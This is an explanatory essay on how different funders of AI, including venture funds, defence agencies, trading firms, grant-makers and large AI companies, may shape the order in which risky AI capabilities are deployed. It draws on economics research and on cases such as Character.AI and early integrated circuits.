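# How funding sources shape which risky AI capabilities are deployed first

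## Who pays for AI, and what it means for a capability to come first

Venture capital funds, defence agencies, trading firms, grant-makers and the large AI companies pay for most of the work on artificial intelligence. They want different things for their money. A trading firm wants to make profits quickly and privately, while a science agency wants findings that anyone can read. These differences may affect which dangerous uses of AI reach the world first, though how much is an open question.

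Automated trading spread decades ago, but biology has nothing comparable. By October 1987, rule-based selling programs were common enough on American markets that the official inquiry partly blamed them for that month's crash, and by about 2010 algorithms accounted for more than half of US share trading. In biology, researchers did not report working viruses with genomes written entirely by an AI model until September 2025, and those viruses infected bacteria in a laboratory.

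Money is one explanation, since a firm with a better trading algorithm can start profiting from it the same day. But trading is also easier for a computer, because the inputs and outputs are numbers and testing an idea doesn't require growing cells. Traders were also their own customers, and they didn't need a regulator to approve each new algorithm. The gap of decades therefore fits several different explanations, and it isn't enough on its own to show which is right.

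### Three dates

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. It is risky if it can seriously harm people other than its buyer and seller. People might date a capability's arrival from at least three events: its demonstration, meaning the first public or documented showing that it works; the first product that a customer can pay for; and its deployment, meaning routine use on real people, markets, networks or battlefields.

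A capability can be demonstrated many years before the public can use it. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in Nevada. The Pentagon's research agency had organised the race and put up the prize. The first paid service began in December 2018, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, started charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the general public there in October 2020, fifteen years after the race. Google's profits paid for most of the work done in between. Which funder brought in driverless cars therefore depends on whether one counts the 2005 demonstration or the 2020 public service.

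The deployment date usually matters most for harm, because a prototype on a test course endangers few people. The exception is a capability that others can copy from a description. For example, a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous is a risk from the day it is demonstrated, even without a product or a customer.

### The five payers

Venture capital funds invest in young firms in exchange for part ownership, and must usually return the money to their own investors within about ten years. A few enormous sales or stock-market listings supply most of the gains, a pattern that PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly survey of American venture deals, calls a power law.

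Defence agencies pay for AI by buying equipment (procurement, which includes contracts for things not yet built) and by funding research. The best-known research funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), through which the Pentagon backs risky projects at companies and universities. DARPA describes its mission as "developing breakthrough technologies for national security". The armed services are mostly responsible for buying the results in quantity.

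Trading firms spend own-account money, meaning their own profits or capital, so they don't need an outside investor's approval. Grant-makers give money that recipients don't have to repay, and they get no ownership in return. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) explain in *Spurring Science* that grants, unlike procurement, fund exploratory research with no guarantee of a successful outcome. The large AI companies spend revenue and money raised from investors, mainly to train and run general-purpose models like those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

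| Payer | Time horizon | What counts as success | Who owns the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funds | About ten years | A few very large sales or listings | The start-up and its shareholders | People the product affects; the fund can lose only its stake |
| Defence agencies | A few years for research, decades for a major weapon | Military advantage | Often the contractor, with rights of use for the government | People on the battlefield, civilians included |
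| Trading firms | Days to a few years | Trading profit | The firm, usually in secret | The firm itself, then other investors |
| Grant-makers | Two to five years | New findings, usually published | The researcher's institution; readers share the knowledge | The public, if someone misuses the findings |
| Large AI companies | Months for a model, years for a data centre | Revenue and a lead over rivals | The company | Users, and people whom users target |

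The rows describe typical cases, and there are many exceptions. The last column matters most for safety. A trading firm is the first to suffer from many of its own mistakes, so it has a reason to prevent errors that would ruin it but much less reason to care about a market-wide panic. The other payers mostly put the risk on someone else from the start.

Some funding doesn't fit in a single row. Chinese government guidance funds are part venture capital and part industrial policy, because the state sets them up both to earn a return and to serve its strategic priorities. They put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

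### How much each one spends

Totals for AI investment are large but hard to compare. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts worldwide venture investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture investment. Stanford HAI, which uses a different database and includes private equity, reports $344.7 billion of "private investment" for the same year. With mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, its total rises to $581.7 billion. The three figures cover overlapping sets of deals, so adding them together would count some deals more than once.

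In the first half of 2026, AI companies took $355.9 billion of American venture money, 86% of the total (SiliconANGLE, *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate*, 2026). That is more than the OECD's worldwide figure for all of 2025. Very little of the growth came from small bets on unknown founders. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter alone.

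The venture total and the large-company total overlap. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in 2025, and AI companies spend most of such funding on computing. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts compute spending in 2025 at about $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, most of it for rented cloud capacity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft spend far more on building data centres, but their capital budgets also cover ordinary cloud business. Sharma and O'Connor, who run venture capital banking at the investment bank William Blair, point out that corporate investors' stakes often come with agreements on computing, so a cloud provider's investment can return to it as a customer's payment.

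Defence figures depend even more on what one counts. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, the first year it gave autonomy its own budget category. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion of that was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft. That sum covers whole aircraft, some of them flown by a person on the ground. Stanford HAI counted federal contracts and similar agreements for AI and found $810 million in 2024, of which the Defense Department accounted for 74%, or about $600 million. The Pentagon's request is more than twenty times that amount. Part of the difference is that one figure is a request for 2026 and the other is awards from 2024, but most of it is probably that aircraft cost more than software.

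The request jumped for fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop (2026) reported $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department, lists $102.5 billion under a broader heading that also includes AI computing centres. Both figures are requests, and Congress would have to pass the entire $102.5 billion separately from its annual spending bills. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in its annual bill. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, Congress had not passed a defence appropriations act for the year. DARPA's budget is much smaller than these requests. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $4.79 billion for the agency in fiscal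 2026, across every field it works in.

US federal grants for AI came to $5.05 billion in 2024, the latest year in Stanford HAI's count, which excludes private philanthropy. About 42% came from the health department and 38% from the National Science Foundation. The trend is uncertain because it depends on how grants are classified as AI. Stanford HAI's series implies that grants rose from about $0.7 billion in 2020 to about $3.4 billion in 2022, whereas Schoeberl and Dohmen found that AI's share of federal grant funding stayed at around 8% from 2017 through 2022. Stanford HAI counts money from when AI work first appears in an award, while Schoeberl and Dohmen used a commercial database's research-field labels.

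There is no public total for what trading firms spend on AI. Most are private companies that do not publish research budgets, and the money they spend on their own account never passes through a funding round that a database could record. Outsiders know less about their spending than about any other payer's, although trading firms have perhaps the longest record of using algorithms.

### Speed and direction

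More money can raise the rate of innovation (how fast work goes overall) or change its direction (which technologies people work on). Only a change of direction can be expected to alter the order in which capabilities arrive.

Suppose a capability needs W units of work and receives r units a year, so it arrives after W/r years. If a trading algorithm needs 10 units, an engineered virus needs 40, and each receives 5 a year, they arrive in year 2 and year 8. If all spending doubles, they arrive in year 1 and year 4. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from six years to three, which leaves less time to write safeguards. To reverse the order, funders would have to put more than four times as much yearly work into viruses as into trading. Real research is messier, because money cannot make cells grow much faster and progress on one capability often helps another.

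That last complication is important because so much of the money isn't designated for a particular use. In Stanford HAI's breakdown of private investment in 2025, the category for AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion, compared with $8.4 billion for cybersecurity, $6.5 billion for financial technology, $5.3 billion for defence and $4.8 billion for biotechnology. A company that trains a general-purpose model raises r for many capabilities at once, by amounts that nobody chose. Some of these are by-product capabilities, which appear in the model although nobody paid for them specifically. A funder can therefore change the direction of innovation unintentionally, in ways that budget lines don't show.

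### Money follows success

Comparing spending with products to see whether the best-funded capabilities came first would prove very little about the effect of funding, because investors also put money into things that already work.

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a product attracting funding. OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by the OECD's count, venture investment in generative AI firms rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023. Funding and products grew together over those years, but much of the causation ran from the product to the money. The trend also depends on which firms are counted. Venture investment in AI firms of all kinds fell by about half, from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023.

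Governments behave the same way. Jules Hurst, the official acting as Pentagon comptroller, justified the 2027 request by saying that drone warfare "is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", DefenseScoop reported. The budget was a response to drones that others were already using. Funding and products can also share a common cause. Cheaper computing, for example, makes a capability both easier to build and more attractive to investors.

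Funders are still relevant. OpenAI needed a lot of money before 2022, and the OECD credits decades of government-funded research with AI's scientific foundations. To judge a funder's influence, one needs to know what would have happened if the money had not been spent or had come from someone else. The useful evidence comes from cases where funding arrived before anyone knew the work would succeed, or where it started or stopped for reasons unrelated to how promising the work was.

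Four answers compete to explain the order in which risky capabilities come into use:

- Funders decide, because investors, agencies and grant-makers choose among possible projects, and what they pass over comes late or never.
- Customers decide, because a capability spreads when someone will pay to use it, and investors go where the buyers are.
- Technical progress decides, because a capability comes when methods, data and computing make it feasible, and if one payer had refused, another would have stepped in.
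- Rules decide, because laws, licences and purchasing requirements hold back some capabilities that already work and let others through.

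## The view that investors and grant-makers choose what gets built

*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) reports that under 0.5% of American start-ups raise venture capital, and that even among firms that had filed for a patent, only 7% went on to raise it. Yet venture funds had backed 47% of the young non-financial companies that listed on American stock markets between 1995 and 2018. A firm with an unproven technology and no revenue can rarely borrow from a bank, so its only realistic sources of money are often venture funds and government agencies.

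The argument that funders hold this power starts from that scarcity. Funders reject most of the proposals they see, and venture funds reject them for much the same reasons, which seldom include danger to the public. On this view, a dangerous capability arrives early if it suits someone with money, late if only a patient public agency will pay for it, and perhaps never if it suits no funder.

### How a venture fund works

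Fund managers raise money from pension funds, university endowments and state investment funds, and have about ten years to return it. According to Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, managers usually invest in start-ups during the first few years, help them grow, and then sell them or list them on a stock market. Successful sales usually come seven to ten years after the investment, so managers have very little time to spare. A start-up first backed in a fund's fourth year has six years to become worth buying before the fund is due to close.

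Managers invest in rounds, and a start-up has to show something new to get the next one, such as a working prototype or its first customers. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) treats each round as an experiment that the investor uses to decide whether to continue. In the paper's example, a start-up needs $4 million for a first stage with a 20% chance of success. If that stage succeeds, investing another $10 million gives a 40% chance of a company worth $100 million.

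An investor who had to commit the whole $14 million at the start would get an 8% chance of $100 million, which is worth $8 million, and so would lose $6 million on average. An investor who funds the same start-up in stages makes the second payment only one time in five. That lowers the average outlay to $6 million, for an average gain of $2 million.

All of that gain comes from finding out early and cheaply whether a project works. Josh Lerner told an investors' conference that venture investing is largely "putting a little money in, figuring out whether something works or not", and then betting much more. He said investors in a chip factory might have to spend billions before they knew whether it could make usable chips (*Long-term investors can help break VC's short-term trap*, 2025), so they could not find out by investing $4 million first.

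Funds also depend on a few very large wins. A fund might put $5 million into each of twenty start-ups and aim to triple its $100 million. If ten return nothing and nine return only what the fund put in, the last has to bring in $255 million, or 51 times the original investment. Managers therefore look for companies that could become enormous, and a solid business that will probably double in value is of little use to them. They can tolerate many failures because a fund can't lose more on a start-up than it invested.

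### One funding rule at two rates of return

A simple rule shows how much the funder's patience matters. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, V its value if it does, T the number of years until it pays, C its cost, and r the yearly return that the funder requires. Leaving aside the option to stop halfway, the funder should pay if

pV / (1 + r)^T > C

Two hypothetical projects each have a 20% chance of being worth $500 million, so the average payoff of each is $100 million. They differ only in cost and timing. A venture fund requires a return of 30% a year, while a public funder accepts 3%.

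| Project | Cost | Years until it pays | Value today at 30% | Value today at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tool | $20m | 4 | $35m | $89m |
| Laboratory system | $60m | 12 | $4.3m | $70m |

The venture fund pays for the software tool and refuses the laboratory system. The public funder would pay for both.

The venture fund would reject the laboratory system for its slowness alone, even if it cost only $20 million. At its real cost, the system would have to be worth about $7 billion on success, fourteen times as much as the software tool, for the fund to accept it. The exact return the fund requires hardly matters. At 24% a year the system is worth $7.6 million, and any funder that wants more than about 4.3% a year will turn it down.

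Even a patient funder has reason to put the software tool ahead of the laboratory system, because at 3% the tool still offers a bigger surplus for a third of the cost and pays eight years sooner. A public funder adds slow projects to what gets built but doesn't put them first. Public funders also can't be relied on to stay patient. The Trump administration cancelled about 700 National Institutes of Health grants, worth $1.8 billion, in under 40 days in early 2025, according to a medical journal's count cited in the report of Lerner's talk.

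Neither test counts harm to third parties. Suppose the software tool, if it succeeds, also does $600 million of damage to people who neither make it nor buy it. It would then do more harm than good, but both funders would still pay for it. Courts can change that by making the company compensate its victims, which lowers V. A public agency could choose to subtract the damage, but requiring only a low return doesn't make it do so.

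### The narrow band of technologies that fit

Lerner and Nanda argue that venture capital suits only a narrow band of technologies. They think the most important factor is how quickly an investor can settle the doubts about a product. Software firms mostly build on proven technology and soon find out whether anyone wants the result, while clean energy and new materials firms take longer to learn whether their products will succeed. Biotechnology is a partial exception because, although trials are slow, drug approval and the rules on who pays for medicines let investors estimate what a successful drug would earn.

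Venture capital returns fit this view. Between December 1991 and September 2019, venture investments in software earned 24% a year before fees, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology. Funds moved toward the sectors with higher returns. Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, put its first fund into 18 firms, including an electric-car maker, a supplier of pig-farming systems and a company working on birth control for dogs. By December 2019, about 90% of its listed investments were in information technology, and about 5% were in health care, materials and energy combined.

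Patents show the same narrowing. Between 2008 and 2017, 48% of the patents filed by venture-backed firms were in those firms' ten most common patent classes, while the ten most common classes among all other filers covered 24% of their patents.

None of this proves that good ideas went unfunded. A 2% return on clean technology could just mean that most of the firms were poor investments and that funds were right to leave. Lerner and Nanda call their discussion of these limits speculative, because so few people have studied them.

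Their stronger point is that few people do the choosing. Of the $284 billion that 985 venture investors raised between 2014 and 2018, the top 50 raised half. A small fund can pay for a start-up's first steps but not its later rounds, so it has to consider at the outset whether a richer fund will want to take over. The preferences of a few dozen firms can therefore shape projects that those firms never see.

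How dangerous a technology is has no bearing on whether it fits the band that funders favor. A companion chatbot fits, and so does a program that finds security holes. A system for designing and growing viruses fits badly, unless the business resembles a drug company. If funders decide what gets built, harms caused through software should generally come before harms that require a laboratory. But cheap, quick testing also makes a technology easier to build, so the same order would appear even if funders had no influence.

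The recent AI boom also complicates the picture. Training a leading model costs far more than an ordinary start-up raises in its first round, yet venture investors have put enormous sums into a handful of companies. Under the funding rule, a high C is no obstacle if V is enormous and T is short. Chatbots quickly gave investors evidence of demand, which seems to have mattered more to them than low cost.

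### What happened when experiments became cheaper

The best evidence on the mechanism comes from Ewens and colleagues, who used Amazon's 2006 launch of cloud services as a natural experiment. Until then, an internet start-up had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone would visit its site. Amazon began renting out computing and storage in small amounts. It had built the systems for its own shops, and neither founders nor investors expected the launch.

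They studied 8,961 start-ups that raised their first early-stage round between 2002 and 2010. Eight industry segments, including software, media and retail, stood to gain from rented computing. Others, such as semiconductors, drugs and energy, had little use for it. They compared how the two groups changed after 2005, so anything that affected all start-ups alike would cancel out.

First funding rounds in the segments that benefited from cloud computing became 15% to 27% smaller relative to those in other segments, but start-ups that survived for three years or more raised as much in total as before. Cloud computing had mostly postponed large expenses until after a start-up had tested its idea, when the investor knew more.

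Investors responded by testing many more firms. The number receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the segments that gained, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere. The newly funded founders were younger and less experienced. More of their companies failed, but those that reached a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value than similar firms elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with funds backing more companies that had a low chance of success but a high potential payoff. In the earlier example, halving the cost of the first stage to $2 million lowers the minimum acceptable chance of first-stage success from 13.3% to 6.7%.

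Over the same period, investors in a first round became 14% to 21% less likely to take a seat on the start-up's board, so the least experienced founders got less supervision than their predecessors. Investors on a board look after their own returns, and it's unclear how often they would stop a profitable but harmful product. They do have reasons to worry about lawsuits, but a fund with dozens of tiny stakes has less time to worry about each company.

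Ewens and colleagues found no sign that the growth in software funding took money away from other fields. Slow, complex technologies received a smaller share because software funding grew. Their data also end in 2010, and the initial change came from Amazon's engineers. Still, the study shows that a change in the cost of testing can alter which firms get started, even when society's needs stay the same.

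### Government money in AI patents

Government agencies don't have to close a fund after ten years, and they have backed AI for decades. In *The direction of technical change in AI*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) tried to measure whether that money changed the field's direction. They collected 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Applicants acknowledged federal funding in 3,597 of them, and government bodies owned another 929. Much of this support was military. The Defense Department supported 46% of the first group, and the Navy owned 40% of the second.

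Simple citation counts miss influence that builds slowly. In the 1980s Bell Labs and IBM patented statistical methods that today's voice assistants build on, and those patents received fewer than 200 citations in thirty years. Iori and colleagues therefore followed chains of citations from the oldest patents to the newest. A patent's score is the number of complete chains that run through it. If three chains lead into a patent and four lead out, it scores 3 × 4 = 12.

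Patents with either kind of government backing scored 224% higher on average, after adjustment for technical field, position in the citation network and a few other features. Separate estimates put the figure at 165% for patents that only acknowledged federal funding and 868% for patents that the government owned. These figures fell to 57% and 634% in a single estimate that included both kinds of backing and adjusted for university ownership.

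The advantage of government-backed patents faded as the field matured. At the start of the citation network, they scored about seven times as high as comparable patents without backing. That ratio fell by about 6% with each further step along the network, and it would reach one after roughly thirty steps. Iori and colleagues conclude that private incentives gradually took over. Siri, for example, grew out of a DARPA-funded research project at SRI International. Venture funds backed the company that came out of the project, and Apple bought that company in 2010.

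These numbers may partly reflect agencies picking fields that were about to take off anyway. To check, the researchers matched each government-backed patent with an unbacked one from a similar technical class and stage. The estimated effect grew, but matching on those two features can't rule out that agencies spotted better ideas. A second check used military patenting as an outside source of variation in public money. Taken literally, the result would mean that government backing multiplies a patent's score by more than 10^17, so at most it indicates the direction of the effect.

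When Iori and colleagues counted ordinary citations instead of chains, government backing generally had a negative effect. They take this as proof that citation counts overlook long-run influence. A sceptic could equally say that the main finding depends on one unusual measure.

Patents are a partial record because many AI researchers publish papers or release code without patenting anything, and trading firms and intelligence agencies keep their best methods secret. The data also end before ChatGPT. A high score shows only that later inventors built on a patent, not whether anyone used the invention on real people or whether it could hurt them. The study supports the modest conclusion that public money, much of it military, probably helped set the early course of AI. Biology has better evidence on whether a grant can pull scientists into work they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

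### Character.AI

Character.AI is an example of a risky consumer product that suited the venture test. Its users talk to invented characters that can act as friends or romantic partners. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model at Google and left in 2021, reportedly because Google would not release it. They opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round in 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

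The product had what a fund looks for. Investors could see within months whether people came back to it, and the potential market was huge. It needed no clinical trial or licence before launch. It attracted millions of users, many of them young.

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families have since sued, claiming that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the service. Because these teenagers were the company's own users, the service is a borderline case of a capability that harms outsiders. But most users paid nothing, and a child with a free account is hardly a buyer who has weighed the risks.

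The business lost money throughout. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. The company switched to cheaper chips and to models that others had released for anyone to adapt, and added advertising, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Colin Adams, the chief executive, gave these figures in a court declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays them from Koebler's reporting.

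Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler reports that the company admitted its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. It planned to auction its assets, and Law360 reports a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney.

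The lawsuits put a price on some of the harm, but only after the product had reached millions of people, and computing bills did more damage to the company. The venture test may still have worked quite well for the investors. Google hired the founders and licensed the technology, which McKim (2026) describes in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* as an unusual route to "acquiring" the company. According to press reports in 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion, which bought out the existing investors. If so, they were paid two years before the bankruptcy.

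An unprofitable capability can be deployed if somebody will pay for the launch and the first few years of losses. Google held back its own conversational model, while venture investors paid for Character.AI to release similar technology. Without those investors, the delay might have been short, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after Character.AI opened to the public, and other companion apps were already on sale.

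### Do investors only pick from what is there?

One objection to this view is that founders and scientists come up with the ideas, while a fund only chooses among those it is offered, and that if it rejects a good one, someone else will fund it.

Much of the time, venture investors follow opportunities that others have created, including customer demand. Janeway and colleagues review older research on 46 new products, from cars and televisions to penicillin, most of which came to market well before a venture industry existed. In each case many firms entered the market and most later disappeared, as happens in a venture boom. Experienced venture investors also put more money into an industry once its share prices start to rise.

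The supply of venture money sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to the ideas available to fund. In 1979 the US Labor Department relaxed its reading of a rule on how cautiously pension funds had to invest, and pension funds began putting money into venture funds. Lerner and Nanda cite earlier work by Lerner and Samuel Kortum, who used that change to show that more venture capital leads to more patents. This is good evidence that funders matter, although it concerns the speed of innovation more than its direction.

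Direction is harder to establish. Janeway and colleagues argue that a boom or a bust can affect which types of firm get funded, regardless of the quality of the ideas available, because fund managers have to invest on a schedule and worry about whether anyone will fund the next round. They describe this research as young. Founders presumably also notice what gets funded and stop proposing projects that investors don't want. If so, the proposals investors receive already reflect their tastes.

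Investors who only picked from a fixed list of ideas would still have power over what gets built if the ideas they rejected couldn't get funding elsewhere. Lerner and Nanda ask why another investor doesn't step in when funds neglect a worthwhile technology. They write that energy companies and other corporations have tried, but that the results were "far from resounding successes".

A funder's refusal probably matters more when few others could pay for the project. A small team with rented computing can show that people like a chatbot, and dozens of funds could pay for that, so one investor's moral objections would delay it by months. A twelve-year laboratory programme might have only two or three possible backers in the world, so one agency's refusal could delay it by a decade.

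## The view that customers choose and investors follow

People who think customers set the order of deployment argue that expected sales decide what gets built. If one investor refuses to fund a product that enough people want, the firm can usually raise money from a venture fund or a bank, or spend its own profits, and it doesn't much matter which. The economist Jacob Schmookler gave an early version of the argument in 1966, in a book with a chapter called "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

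This view predicts that dangerous AI capabilities arrive roughly in order of how much buyers will pay for them. A buyer could be a bank, an army or a criminal gang. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce demand unless the buyer cares about it or has to pay for it. People who need something but can't pay for it don't add to demand either. Economists have used this argument to explain why drug companies do so little research on malaria, since most people who catch it can't pay much. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that protects people who aren't customers has a very small market.

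### How market size affects research

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, set out a simple model of this for drugs. The firm with the best drug in a class earns a profit of π a year until a rival brings out a better one, which happens at an average rate of n times a year. If the interest rate is r, owning the best drug is worth π/(r + n). Each dollar of research produces a small fraction δ of a new drug. Firms therefore keep entering until the expected reward for spending a dollar, δπ/(r + n), falls to one dollar. Rearranging gives

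n = δπ − r

Suppose a new drug costs $500 million to research on average, the leading drug earns $100 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. Then n is 0.15 new drugs a year, or about one every seven years. If the market doubles, n rises to 0.35, or about one every three years. If the leading drug would earn less than $25 million a year, nobody does any research.

The formula can also represent the rival views. A field where the science is easier has a higher δ. Funders affect r through the return they require. At the 30% return that the venture fund required in the earlier example, the $100 million market would attract no research, and the leading drug would have to earn more than $150 million a year. The customer view in effect assumes that any firm with a good market can raise money at a moderate rate, so that π explains most of the differences between products.

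### Drugs for an ageing population

Good products create their own markets, so a link between sales and innovation doesn't show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the baby boom, which changed the size of drug markets for reasons that had almost nothing to do with drug research. Between 1970 and 2000, a very large generation of Americans moved from youth into middle age, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and enlarged the market for those that middle-aged people take.

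They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and let only the age groups' populations and incomes change, so a better heart drug couldn't enlarge its own measured market by attracting more spending. They then compared each potential market's size with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved.

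Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The size of this effect is easier to believe because a 1% rise in the potential market was also associated with about a 4% rise in the actual one, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales. Federal research spending in each drug category had a small and statistically insignificant effect, and including it barely changed the estimated effect of market size. This is evidence against the view that funders decide, but it covers only one kind of funder, in an industry whose companies can often pay for research themselves.

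The estimate is somewhat fragile. When antibiotics are excluded, it falls to 1.7% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) used better data and newer methods in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* and found a much weaker response. In their preferred estimate, a 1% larger expected market brings 0.23% more new drugs, so doubling the market would bring only about 17% more. They calculate that each additional new drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. Market size seems to affect which drugs companies develop, but probably less than the first estimate implied.

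### When the customer is a government

Consumers mostly choose among products already on sale, but a government can specify what it wants, pay for it before it exists and promise to buy thousands of units. That promise gives the supplier much less reason to fear building something nobody wants. A government that pays in advance is also a funder, which makes the view that customers choose harder to separate from the view that funders do.

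The promise of later sales seems to matter in its own right. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of American government contracts to listed companies. Research contracts often came with an implicit promise that a successful firm would get the production contract without competing for it. Firms that won such research contracts increased their own spending on science. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, an earlier version of the study, reports that this effect weakened as the government separated research contracts from production contracts, which is what one would expect if firms were investing mainly to win the later sales.

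A buyer's terms can also change which problems inventors work on. The best evidence comes from artificial limbs, which governments bought in large numbers during the American Civil War and the First World War. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, read about 1,200 patents from the two periods, noted what each emphasised, such as comfort or low cost, and then trained a model to classify roughly 750,000 more. Limb patents rose to about 2.6 times the number expected from trends in other medical and mechanical fields.

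In the Civil War, the Union government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. A leading manufacturer had told officials that a leg cost him $150 to make, and suppliers generally couldn't charge the soldier the difference, so they had to find cheaper methods or lose money. Clemens and Rogers tracked three traits linked to easier production: low cost, simplicity and adjustability. Averaged across the three traits, the share of limb patents emphasising a trait more than doubled from 16%. The shift was larger for arms, where the government's price covered less of the pre-war cost.

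Civil War soldiers who lost a limb could choose an artificial one from an approved list, and inventors paid more attention to comfort. By the First World War, military doctors chose the limbs, and they wanted veterans back at work. Patents put less emphasis on comfort and more on attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking. A change in contract terms may also explain why inventors paid less attention to cheap production in that war. The most common government contract then repaid the supplier's costs and added a profit. Clemens and Rogers don't know the exact terms for limbs, though, and two wars fifty years apart differ in many other ways.

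These patents mostly led to real products. Firms with patents supplied nearly all the artificial legs that Union veterans had received by May 1866. But when the government later let veterans take cash instead of a replacement limb, most took the cash. A government can create a market for something its users don't much want. And if a contract doesn't cover harm to bystanders, suppliers have little reason to reduce that harm. The US Air Force has tried inviting small firms to propose their own ideas instead of giving them a detailed specification.

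### Missiles, moon rockets and the integrated circuit

An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented one in 1958, and companies began selling them in 1961. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, finds that the armed forces paid for little of Kilby's research. Texas Instruments spent its own money because it expected large military orders, which Mowery compares to a prize. The armed forces had also funded their own projects to shrink electronics, but none of them produced the design that prevailed.

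The earliest chip buyers were almost all public agencies. NASA's Apollo guidance computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the *1962* entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of the chip industry. By 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile program had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer. Mowery gives total sales and the government's share, which together show roughly what the government spent.

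| Year | US sales of integrated circuits | Government share | Implied government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | 100% | $4m |
| 1965 | $79m | 55% | $43m |
| 1969 | $413m | 36% | $149m |
| 1974 | $1,204m | 20% | $241m |
| 1978 | $2,080m | 10% | $208m |

Government purchases kept growing until the 1970s, even as their share of the market shrank. Early military orders helped create the civilian market because producers got better with practice. Production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the cumulative output of circuits doubled, so after three doublings a circuit cost between a third and a half as much to make as it had at first. Businesses that would not have paid the 1962 price could then afford to buy.

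Research funding and orders also went to different firms. In 1959, before the integrated circuit went on sale, newer semiconductor firms received 22% of federal research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. Mowery concludes that military purchasing, which often favoured new firms, shaped the industry at least as much as research funding did.

There is also some evidence that funders matter. Robert Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, a rival of Texas Instruments, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had grown into about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. He was selling to the military at the time, and his figures don't show how much the companies would have spent without the government money.

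The Pentagon lost its influence over chip development when it stopped being the main customer. In 1980 it launched a programme to develop very fast chips to military specifications, budgeted at slightly more than $200 million over six years. The programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery sees this as a sign that the government could do little in a market dominated by commercial buyers. With general-purpose AI models, governments are probably closer to the Pentagon's position in 1980 than to its position in 1962, because consumers and businesses are the main customers. Governments are the main customers for weapons, since hardly anyone else can legally buy them.

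### Telling customers and investors apart

A good venture investor tries to predict what customers will buy. In the funding rule from the previous section, the value of a successful project is mostly a forecast of its sales. If investors forecast perfectly, they would back the products customers would want, and a list of who funded what couldn't show whether investors or customers had decided which products were developed. More useful evidence comes from cases where investors' preferences change and customers' don't, or the reverse.

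Sometimes a buyer appears without any new investors. In 1991 American health officials recommended that all infants get a hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay for flu vaccination. Acemoglu and Linn cite Amy Finkelstein's finding that drug companies responded to these decisions, and to an earlier one that protected them from lawsuits, by starting significantly more trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned. Similarly, the number of American artificial limb makers grew during the Civil War, from five in the 1860 census to at least seventeen by 1865.

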